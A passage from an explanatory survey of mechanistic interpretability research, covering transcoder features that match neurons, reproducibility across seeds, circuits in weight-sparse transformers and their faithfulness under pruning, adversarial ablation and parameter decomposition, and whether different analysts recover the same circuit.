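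The researchers also traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, this time in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 important neurons and grouped 23 that had meaningful descriptions under labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. This is good evidence that neurons can represent recognisable steps, but the 23 grouped neurons make up less than a tenth of the circuit.

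### Transcoder features that match neurons

If neurons work this well, part of a transcoder's success may come from copying them. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 open transcoders. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to zero.

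Finding a neuron's encoder vector takes an extra step, because recent models multiply two signals to get an activation:

activation = σ(gate · x) × (up · x)

Here x is the MLP's input, gate and up are the neuron's two weight vectors, and σ is a non-linear function. The neuron's activation is strongly positive mostly when x points along gate + up, and strongly negative mostly when x points along gate − up. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat every neuron as two units, one for each sign.

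Neuron features are a small part of the dictionary but are often active. In one transcoder two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 8.9% of the features and 63.8% of the activations. They are also common in attribution graphs. The table gives their share of feature nodes when each graph keeps the 25 most influential features per token.

| Model | First third of layers | Middle third | Last third |
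|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 30% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 16% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 22% | 63% | 53% |

In late layers, then, a graph of transcoder features is largely a graph of neurons, though the features aren't exact copies. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature was typically active about a third as often as its neuron, so it may capture a narrower and clearer part of what the neuron responds to.

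### What reproduces with another random seed

A feature that reflects something in the model should reappear when someone trains the dictionary again. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different random seeds disagree on most features. Shabalin and Piotrowski later trained pairs of transcoders, differing only in their seed, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had one with an encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7.

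| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Neuron features among them | Share of activations from recurring features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 (74%) | 24.9% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) | 13.7% |

A dictionary about thirty times as large had only about twice as many recurring features. Even in the smallest dictionary, features that did not recur produced 70% of the activations.

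One reason features don't match across training runs is that many changed little during training. The runs used TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, here 64. In one transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors of features that didn't match neurons had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions. Another run starts from different directions, so features that stay close to where they started can't match.

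The result depends on the type of transcoder. A transcoder with 262,000 features and JumpReLU, the activation function that *Circuit Tracing* used, had 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurred without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski's broader claim that only neuron features recur across seeds doesn't hold for this transcoder, and they leave the explanation to future work.

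Recurrence is also imperfect evidence about the model. Two runs share the same data and sparsity penalty, so both could learn the same artefact, such as the memorising feature in Olah's toy model. Conversely, if a model represents a quantity along a curve, two dictionaries may divide the curve at different points, so their features won't match even though both sets describe something real.

An ablation experiment tested some of the features more directly. Earlier researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski took a transcoder for that layer and selected the 87 features that write mainly to the same directions as these neurons. Of these, 63 closely matched one of the neurons and the other 24 matched less well.

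| Removed from layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| The 63 close matches | 75.2% |
| The 24 weaker matches | No noticeable change |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |

They suggest that the 24 weaker matches are artefacts of incomplete training. But removing them along with the other 63 lowered accuracy by a further 45 points. The two groups may carry overlapping information, in which case removing only the smaller group would have little effect, as with backup heads.

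### Were the neuron baselines alike?

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) compared transcoders with the model's neurons, setting all neurons with activations below a threshold to zero and trying a range of thresholds. Both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders did substantially better on reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability as rated by language models.

Anthropic's test was harder than the one in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. It required the chosen neurons to reproduce the output of whole MLP layers on varied text, with the other neurons set to zero. The neurons in the agreement circuit only had to reproduce one choice between verb forms, with the other neurons set to their mean activations. A small set of neurons can pass the easier test and fail the harder one, so the results don't contradict each other.

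The threshold may also have put neurons at a disadvantage. In Qwen 3, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that typical activations grow about tenfold from early to late layers, so a single threshold for the whole model keeps too few neurons in some layers or too many in others. They instead kept a fixed number of neurons per layer. On Gemma 3 4B, these neurons still reconstructed the MLP's output badly at first, with an error larger than the output's variance.

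They then trained a linear map to correct each layer's output. With this correction, KL divergence from the original model was lower for neurons than for transcoders, although the neurons' reconstruction error remained much higher. This suggests that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's predictions. However, the comparison favoured neurons, because the training aimed partly to lower that same divergence and the paper describes no such tuning for the transcoders. On the replacement score for attribution graphs, neurons did worse than Google's Gemma Scope transcoders at practical sparsity levels, but not worse than TopK transcoders.

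How interpretable a unit seems depends on which of its activations people examine. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten text excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit another excerpt belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the full range of activations.

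Transcoders also found some concepts that no single neuron represents. For 1,500 two-word phrases such as "social security", the researchers picked the feature or neuron that best detected each phrase in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B. In 75.6% of cases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with none for neurons. When the same model translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings were active, and the transcoder combined neurons into a clearer "red" feature. Neither result shows that the model itself uses the combined unit.

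### A model whose sparse units are known

These disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows the true units of an ordinary model. *Sparse Transformer* avoids this problem by training a model whose MLP outputs are sums of known vectors. The model has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight strongest for each token. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* instead sets most of the model's weights to zero, rather than limiting its activations.

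The neurons are also fairly easy to understand. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to predict which texts would activate the neuron. Its accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 60.5% for neurons from a dense model with the same prediction loss.

The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer and measured how well each recovered the output vectors of the true neurons:

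recovery = (1/N) Σ max cos(uᵢ, rⱼ), summed over all true vectors i

For each true vector uᵢ, the program finds the learned vector rⱼ with the highest cosine similarity, then averages these similarities to get the recovery. For example, two true vectors with best matches of 0.9 and 0.5 give a recovery of 0.7. Random vectors would score roughly 0.24 with this many features and dimensions.

| Dictionary | Transcoder | SAE |
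|---|---|---|
| 8 active features, the true number | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| 4 active features | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| 16 active features | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active features | 0.559 | 0.365 |

The transcoder did best in every setting, but its recovery was far from complete. A similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, although the transcoder's reconstruction error was only about 1%. Low error therefore doesn't guarantee that a dictionary contains the right units, even when its size and sparsity are exactly right.

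Matryoshka training requires the first part of a dictionary to work without the rest, which should preserve general features and reduce splitting. It lowered recovery here, but this model's true units have no built-in hierarchy, so the test may not suit Matryoshka training.

The measure also doesn't fall when a dictionary contains false units. A dictionary could contain every true vector along with thousands of invented ones and still score 1, so the measure can't show how many of the learned features belong to the model.

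The result only partly carries over to ordinary models. Transcoders consistently outperform SAEs, but the exact scores come from a tiny model with a narrow range of concepts, and every dictionary had the correct number of features. In an ordinary model, nobody knows that number or whether the MLP's output is a sum of a few vectors.

The model also provides a case where plain neurons would be the wrong units. The researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, and its error was 7.8%. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined patterns involving body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. Training a transcoder on this dense layer and comparing its features with the original sparse neurons would test whether transcoders can undo such mixing.

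## Do models trained with sparse weights yield circuits that can be trusted?

SAEs and transcoders are used to find sparse units in models that weren't trained to have them. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained small transformers in which almost every weight is zero, so each neuron has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, November 2025). An analyst can follow a circuit in such a model through individual neurons and weights without first learning a dictionary, but still has to find out which neurons and weights the model uses for a given task. A replication showed that this step can go wrong.

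### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 and were trained on Python code. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The program also limits activations, but less strictly, keeping about a quarter of them at each node location.

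A node in these circuits is a single neuron, a single channel of an attention head's queries, keys or values, or a place where a layer reads or writes a single entry of the residual stream. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks for finding circuits. In each task, the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or double closing quote. A mask switches each node on or off for all prompts and positions, and gradient descent adjusts the mask to lower both the task loss and the number of nodes. Nodes that are off are fixed at their mean activation over the training text. The goal is the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. They then rescale and shift the pruned model's logits, because pruning often leaves its probabilities badly calibrated. The researchers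 say it's unclear whether this correction is principled.

When dense models were pruned in the same way, their circuits at a given task loss were about 16 times as large as those in a sparse model that predicted the training text about equally well. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

### A circuit small enough to draw

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive on both kinds of opening quote, so it detects that a string has begun. A second neuron is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one, so its sign shows which type it was.

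An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote, whichever kind it is. The head then copies the quote type to the last position, where a positive value promotes the double closing quote, while a negative value promotes the single one. The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in this circuit.

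A second circuit, which determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two, led to predictions about the full model. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and a later head makes the model output two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens the average is only 0.05. If the model works this way, it should close a long nested list with one bracket too few. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also got the model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. These errors are stronger evidence than the circuit's low loss, because the researchers predicted them from how the circuit works and observed them without ablating anything.

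### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they gain little speed from scattered zeros. In a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In a summary of the work, Gao doesn't expect anyone to train frontier models this way and hopes for a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

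To learn about existing dense models, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and connected the two with bridges, one before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back. Training penalises translation errors. It also penalises any difference between the dense model's output and that of mixed models, which run the early layers of one network, then a bridge, then the later layers of the other.

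The researchers used the bridges to test two nodes. In the sparse model, they changed a node for quote type so that a double quote looked like a single one. When they translated this change into the dense model, its probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. The same kind of test on a node that helps determine whether a line ends in a colon had a weaker effect. Both results suggest the two networks represent some of the same information. They don't establish that the dense model uses the sparse model's circuit to compute it, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

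### Where mean ablation falls short

Gao and colleagues state that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", a test that swaps activations that should be interchangeable if a hypothesis is correct. In a related check, they restricted every node in a circuit to two values. The circuits still worked for some tasks but not for others.

In early experiments, working circuits were much harder to find when the excluded nodes took values from ordinary training text, as causal scrubbing requires, than when they were fixed at their means. The researchers still preferred mean ablation to patching between paired prompts, which misses whatever the two prompts share. For example, in the task of remembering whether a variable holds a string or a set, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching can't reveal the nodes that copy the name.

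### A replication finds unfaithful circuits

In early 2026, Drori, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, trained sparse models on short English stories and pruned them on three tasks. The first is to continue text such as "when Rita went home," with "she", the second is a simplified version of IOI, and the third is to end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on the first two tasks, but only two of the sparse models did on the third. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori set the excluded nodes to zero instead of their means because this usually gave smaller circuits.

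Drori then changed the first task into a nonsensical one, where the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's name. Pruning still found a circuit that was over 95% accurate, though it had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible version. If pruning can build a circuit for a rule the model had no reason to learn, a small circuit with a low loss isn't enough to show that the model has a mechanism for the task.

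Other evidence came from comparing nodes in the full and pruned models. In one pronoun circuit, the full model's attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned model has no query or key nodes left, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes are strongly active only on names, so their average over the sentence mostly carries information about the name. The pruned circuit therefore predicts the right pronoun without the step the full model uses to find the name.

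Pruning also changed what some nodes do. One node in a question-mark circuit separates questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't indicate which kind of sentence it was. A node in an IOI circuit is positive on men's names in the full model and negative on women's names in the pruned model. Labelling such nodes from the pruned model alone would misdescribe what they do in the full model.

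The IOI circuits also failed on new prompts. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and should continue with "him", the pronoun for the first person named. Drori pruned only on sentences with one man and one woman. On those, a circuit can choose the right pronoun by using the first person's gender or the opposite of the second person's. With two men or two women, the second rule gives the wrong answer. The largest model was right on 81% of these same-gender prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts.

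### How normalisation can hide missing parts

Small circuits score so well partly because the normalisation step before the unembedding divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.2 in the direction of the right answer, and the stream has a size of 10. The signal after division is 2 / 10 = 0.2. If pruning leaves only two of these nodes and reduces the stream's size to 1, the signal after division is 0.4 / 1 = 0.4, which is twice the original.

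Drori tested this by freezing the divisor at its value in the full model. In the example, the two nodes would then give only 0.04, so the circuit would need more nodes. As expected, freezing made circuits much larger at the same loss. On same-gender prompts, it improved the largest model's circuits but worsened a smaller model's. Drori suspects that the settings for each pruning experiment may have affected this comparison. Freezing stops a circuit from benefiting from a changed divisor, but the smaller model's results show that it doesn't guarantee a faithful circuit.

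### Is the problem the pruning or the training?

Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. All four problems arose when an optimiser searched for a small set of nodes with a low task loss, and an optimiser could exploit a dense model in the same way. Zero ablation may have made the problems worse. Drori thinks mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, although a pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes.

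This problem also affects the main evidence for sparse training, because the 16-fold difference in circuit size comes from pruning both sparse and dense models. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a pruning method that finds faithful circuits. If those circuits are much larger in sparse models as well, the advantage of sparse training could shrink.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied models trained with sparse weights without pruning them for a particular task. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules for when each weight matters, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't.

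Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, which reverses 80% of the increase. Restoring it only everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.009, which reverses 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so it scores 0.8 and passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule that applies to more than half of the text fails regardless of its score. The table shows how many nonzero weights had a rule that kept working on ten new samples of text.

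| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models offer the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text, and this comparison supports the claim that sparse training makes individual weights easier to understand. But most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule, and a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Many weights may also have roles that a short rule about nearby tokens can't express.

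### Removing parts at random, or in the worst way

Mean and zero ablation can miss components whose effects cancel, because they test only what happens when everything outside the circuit is removed at once. Suppose one excluded component raises the right answer's logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both changes nothing, so they appear irrelevant. Removing only one shifts the logit by 3, which shows that the model's answer depends on both. An optimiser that can choose among thousands of nodes can find many such combinations.

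A stricter test removes different subsets of the excluded components, fully or partly, and requires the output to stay the same each time. For each component, the program sets

mask = g + (1 − g) · r

Here g is the component's importance, from 0 to 1, and r can be any number from 0 to 1. A component with g = 1 always stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on, depending on r. Stochastic ablation draws each r at random, while adversarial ablation uses an optimiser to search for the values of r that change the output most.

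Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared these tests in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using the sentence "The princess lost her crown". Their model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They made two circuits for this prediction, one by removing everything outside the circuit at once and one by using stochastic and adversarial ablation during the search. The circuits' components are small parts of the model's weight matrices, described below. The table gives the probability of "her" under each test.

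| Circuit | Importance used as the mask | Stochastic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 components | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 components | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Some of the six components pass the information that a princess is female on to the next word, and others detect the verb "lost" and promote a pronoun. But the circuit lacks the parts that suppress other answers. A test that replaced "princess" with "lady" would not have exposed this problem, because the six components still predict "her". Random ablation didn't expose it either, and a circuit of 14 components found with random ablation alone also fell below 0.0005 under the adversary.

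In a second example, the full model predicts ">" after "< u , v" with a probability of 0.547. When the researchers removed the second-layer attention outputs at "v" that belonged to the circuit for this prediction, the probability fell to 0.015. Removing the same outputs from the circuit left the probability near 1 when everything outside the circuit was off, but lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial ablation, so only the adversarial test showed how much the model depended on them.

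An adversary can also be so strong that it makes a reasonable circuit look false. Suppose 1,000 unused components each add a tiny amount to a logit, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01, so that they cancel. Removing each with a 50% chance typically shifts the total by about 0.16, but an adversary that removes only the negative ones shifts it by 5. In their evaluations, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of texts, so the ablations can't be tailored to the noise in each text. They haven't settled how robust a circuit should be.

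### Splitting up the weights

The adversarial test comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a trained model's weights into simple parts instead of training the model to be sparse. It writes each weight matrix as a sum:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction, v, from the incoming activations and writes one direction, u, to the output. A second network predicts the importance g of every part at each token. Training requires the parts to add up to the original matrix, minimises the number of important parts, and penalises any change in the model's output when the unimportant ones are ablated. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used random ablations and tested the method on toy models. Christensen and Smith (2025) extended it to transformers, where it recovered an induction circuit in a toy model and found parts of GPT-2 small for concepts such as "golf". The 2026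 version, VPD, adds the adversary.

VPD split the 67-million-parameter model into about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 matter at each token. The parts can span several attention heads, so the method also applies to attention layers, which ordinary transcoders do not decompose. When the researchers kept only the parts with nonzero importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original did after using 12% of its training compute. The decomposition was only partly robust, because parts that VPD marks as unimportant can still change the output greatly in the right combination. The divergence from the original model's output rose from 0.83 after the adversary had taken 20 optimisation steps to 25.3 after 160.

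The researchers judged their approach more or less ready for larger models when they announced *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Later results are less encouraging for VPD itself. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one weight matrix in each of three models. They then asked a language model to find the odd one out among five texts, four on which one part of the matrix was active and one on which a different part was active. Guessing would score 0.20.

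| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Cao and colleagues' own method, ASPD, ties each part of a weight matrix to a sparse feature of the activations and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output directly. VPD learns partly from changes in the model's final output, which is a weaker signal in a deep network. In GPT-2 small, ASPD also found parts that match known steps of the IOI circuit. Removing one query part and one key part from an S-inhibition head largely suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. However, Cao and colleagues left out the ablation losses because these had mixed or harmful effects, so nothing in ASPD's training prevents its parts from cancelling each other.

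Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a trained dense model instead of training a sparse one from scratch. They approximate a weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. They tested this on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, where they replaced only one matrix. At the same sufficiency and necessity scores, their circuits needed fewer connections than those from transcoders or a version of VPD. They rank units by attribution instead of optimising a mask for the task, which gives the search less freedom to assemble a circuit the model doesn't use. But their main tests set all the excluded units to their means at once, so the tests could still miss excluded units whose effects cancel.

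## Would a second analyst recover the same circuit?

Drori pruned the same sparse model many times, and an analyst who ran the search once would have seen only one of the resulting circuits. Two analysts may get different circuits because they use different prompts or settings, or because several circuits in the model meet the same criteria, a problem called non-identifiability. Collecting more prompts reduces sampling noise but can't resolve non-identifiability.

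### Two accounts that both pass

Suppose a small network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when they differ. It has four neurons, arranged in two routes:

Route 1 = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

Route 2 = ReLU(a + b) − 2 · ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network outputs 1 if the two routes add up to more than 0.5.

| a | b | Route 1 | Route 2 | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
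| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each route alone gives the right answer on every input, and deleting either of its two neurons causes an error. Both routes are therefore sufficient and minimal, although they share no neurons and follow different procedures. Route 1 checks whether one input exceeds the other, while Route 2 counts the ones and cancels the result if there are two. Each route fails a necessity test, because the other still produces the right answer when it is removed. The two routes together pass that test but aren't minimal, so no circuit in this network meets all three criteria.

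Even a single circuit can have two interpretations. A neuron that is on exactly when both its inputs are on computes AND if "on" means true, but OR if "on" means false.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments that searched exhaustively for such cases in small networks trained on Boolean functions. In some, the experimenters found a circuit and then interpreted it. In others, they proposed an algorithm and then looked for it in the network. They found multiple circuits with no errors, multiple interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that passed causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

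Stricter criteria don't necessarily single out one circuit. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván showed that, under the formal definitions Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit, a faithful, complete and minimal circuit can contain a smaller one that also meets all three definitions.

### Resampling the prompts

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They measured the exact patching effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect, so some of the variation exists even without approximation. When they estimated the effects with EAP's gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

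They then used a bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets from the original one, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and searched for a circuit in each. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. The index averaged about 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 edges each would have that index if they shared 72 edges (72/128).

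Newly generated datasets gave a higher average of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. These figures aren't fully comparable because the paraphrasing experiment left out subject–verb agreement. Stability under paraphrasing may depend on how much the wording changes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits, so some of the disagreement may come from the model itself.

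Changing the analysis settings had larger effects in some cases. On Greater-Than in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges. Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so their error rates gave no reason to prefer either one. On IOI, all seven circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so comparing them doesn't show how much working circuits vary.

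### Thousands of defensible analyses

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices at once for IOI in GPT-2 small:

- the method for scoring edges
- the type of ablation
- the source of the altered prompts
- the evaluation metric
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the prompt wording
- the random seed, which selects the prompts

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

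A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Mahale wanted to know whether these statements were stable enough for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The most common statement (41%) described a large circuit mainly in early layers, and the second most common (28%) described a small one mainly in late layers.

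| Circuits compared | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All circuits | 73.2% |
| Circuits found with the same metric | 59.4% |
| Circuits of the same size, comparing only their layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, comparing only their layers | 38.2% |

Fixing the metric helped more than fixing any of the other six choices, while fixing the seed made almost no difference. The discovered circuits were more consistent than random circuits of the same size, but more than a quarter of pairs still differed on where the computation took place.

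The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.04, partly because the circuits varied widely in size. A third had 10 edges, and 27% had 10,000. A circuit of 10 edges can't have an index above 0.001 with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. One of the four metrics also supplied 52% of the circuits, because almost none failed the threshold under that metric, while at least 63% failed under each of the other three.

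Different edges could still do the same job, so Mahale checked whether the circuits succeeded on the same prompts. On average, two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two circuits are each right half the time, they would agree on 50% of prompts by chance. Agreement on 60% would then give a kappa of (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2. Mahale found an average kappa of 0.015, so one circuit's success on a prompt barely predicted the other's. Mahale argues from this that the circuits aren't interchangeable.

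The evidence supports that conclusion better for the whole collection than for circuits that work well. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time, close to guessing between two names, so a low kappa between two of them may mean only that neither performs the task. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts. Their kappa was also low, but they differed only in where their few errors fell. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia 160M.

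### Different edges, the same copying rule

Makou and colleagues kept the discovery method and its settings fixed within each model and varied the input words. The model had to predict D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. The words came from four bands of frequency in the training text, plus a mixed control. The researchers ran ACDC on three samples from each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), producing 75 circuits.

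Each of the 75 circuits outperformed all 100 random edge sets of the same size. This shows that the searches found something relevant to the task, but the comparison can't help anyone choose among the circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different samples of the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Most of the difference between circuits from different bands would therefore have appeared without any change in word frequency.

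To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one condition. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition where they had found the extra edges, and by 73.3 points on the others. If the edges had been specialised for rare or common words, the gain on the other conditions should have been much smaller. The researchers call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialisation". They found a similar pattern in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement.

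They also swapped internal states between prompts from different frequency bands in the full models. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This is evidence, independent of any circuit that ACDC found, that these models represent the answer in a common form.

To check that the method can detect differences, Makou and colleagues built a task with two known mechanisms. Small transformers either copied an answer from the prompt or recalled it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed in six models that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's data, while the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

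The copying circuits weren't perfect substitutes, however. In the largest model, circuits found with common words were right 71.7% of the time on rarer words, while circuits found with rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on common ones. The circuits found with rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. Both sets may run the same computation, but an analyst who needs good performance on rare words still has reason to prefer the larger circuits.

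### Do the two studies disagree?

The two studies mostly measure different things. Makou and colleagues kept the discovery procedure the same and tested whether changing the input words changes the mechanism. Nearly all their circuits performed the task well, and the study shows that different edges don't prove different mechanisms. Mahale changed the procedure, including the ablation and the metric, which partly determine what a circuit is supposed to explain. Many of the resulting circuits performed poorly, which shows that circuits proposed for the same task aren't all equivalent.

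The copying study also provides evidence that the discovery procedure can affect a circuit's function. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, ACDC's circuits were right 88% of the time, while EAP-IG's circuits of the same size were right 2% of the time. EAP-IG needed five times as many edges to reach 60%.

The studies do conflict if we extend either conclusion to circuit discovery in general. Agreement between answers isn't enough to settle this, because two circuits that are each right on 90% of prompts would agree on 82% by chance, and the copying circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78–93%. The transfer experiments are therefore more informative. A direct comparison would take equally large circuits from Mahale's study that perform the task well and test whether the edges found under one setting also help under another.

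Sometimes circuits differ because the model treats two kinds of input differently. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) defines circuit stability as the consistency of a model's circuit across parts of a task. Sun ranks all edges by the effect of ablating them and compares the rankings, instead of choosing a fixed set of edges. For addition in Gemma 2 2B, Sun divided the problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand. At a rank correlation cutoff of 0.6, the groups formed about five families, including one of problems with a longer first number and one of problems with a longer second number.

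Swapping the two numbers never changes the right answer, but in some cases it changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The differences between circuits coincided with this difference in behaviour, which suggests that the model handles the two orders differently but doesn't show that the circuit differences cause the accuracy gap. The number of families depends on the cutoff, since a cutoff of 0.4 puts all 64 groups in one family.

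### Why an efficient search may miss the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that finding the smallest circuit that works is hard for multilayer perceptrons, so analysts may not be able to avoid arbitrary choices by always looking for it. Even for one input, deciding whether any circuit below a given size reproduces the network's output is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. Finding a circuit guaranteed to be close to the smallest size is also intractable, under all the kinds of approximation studied in the paper.

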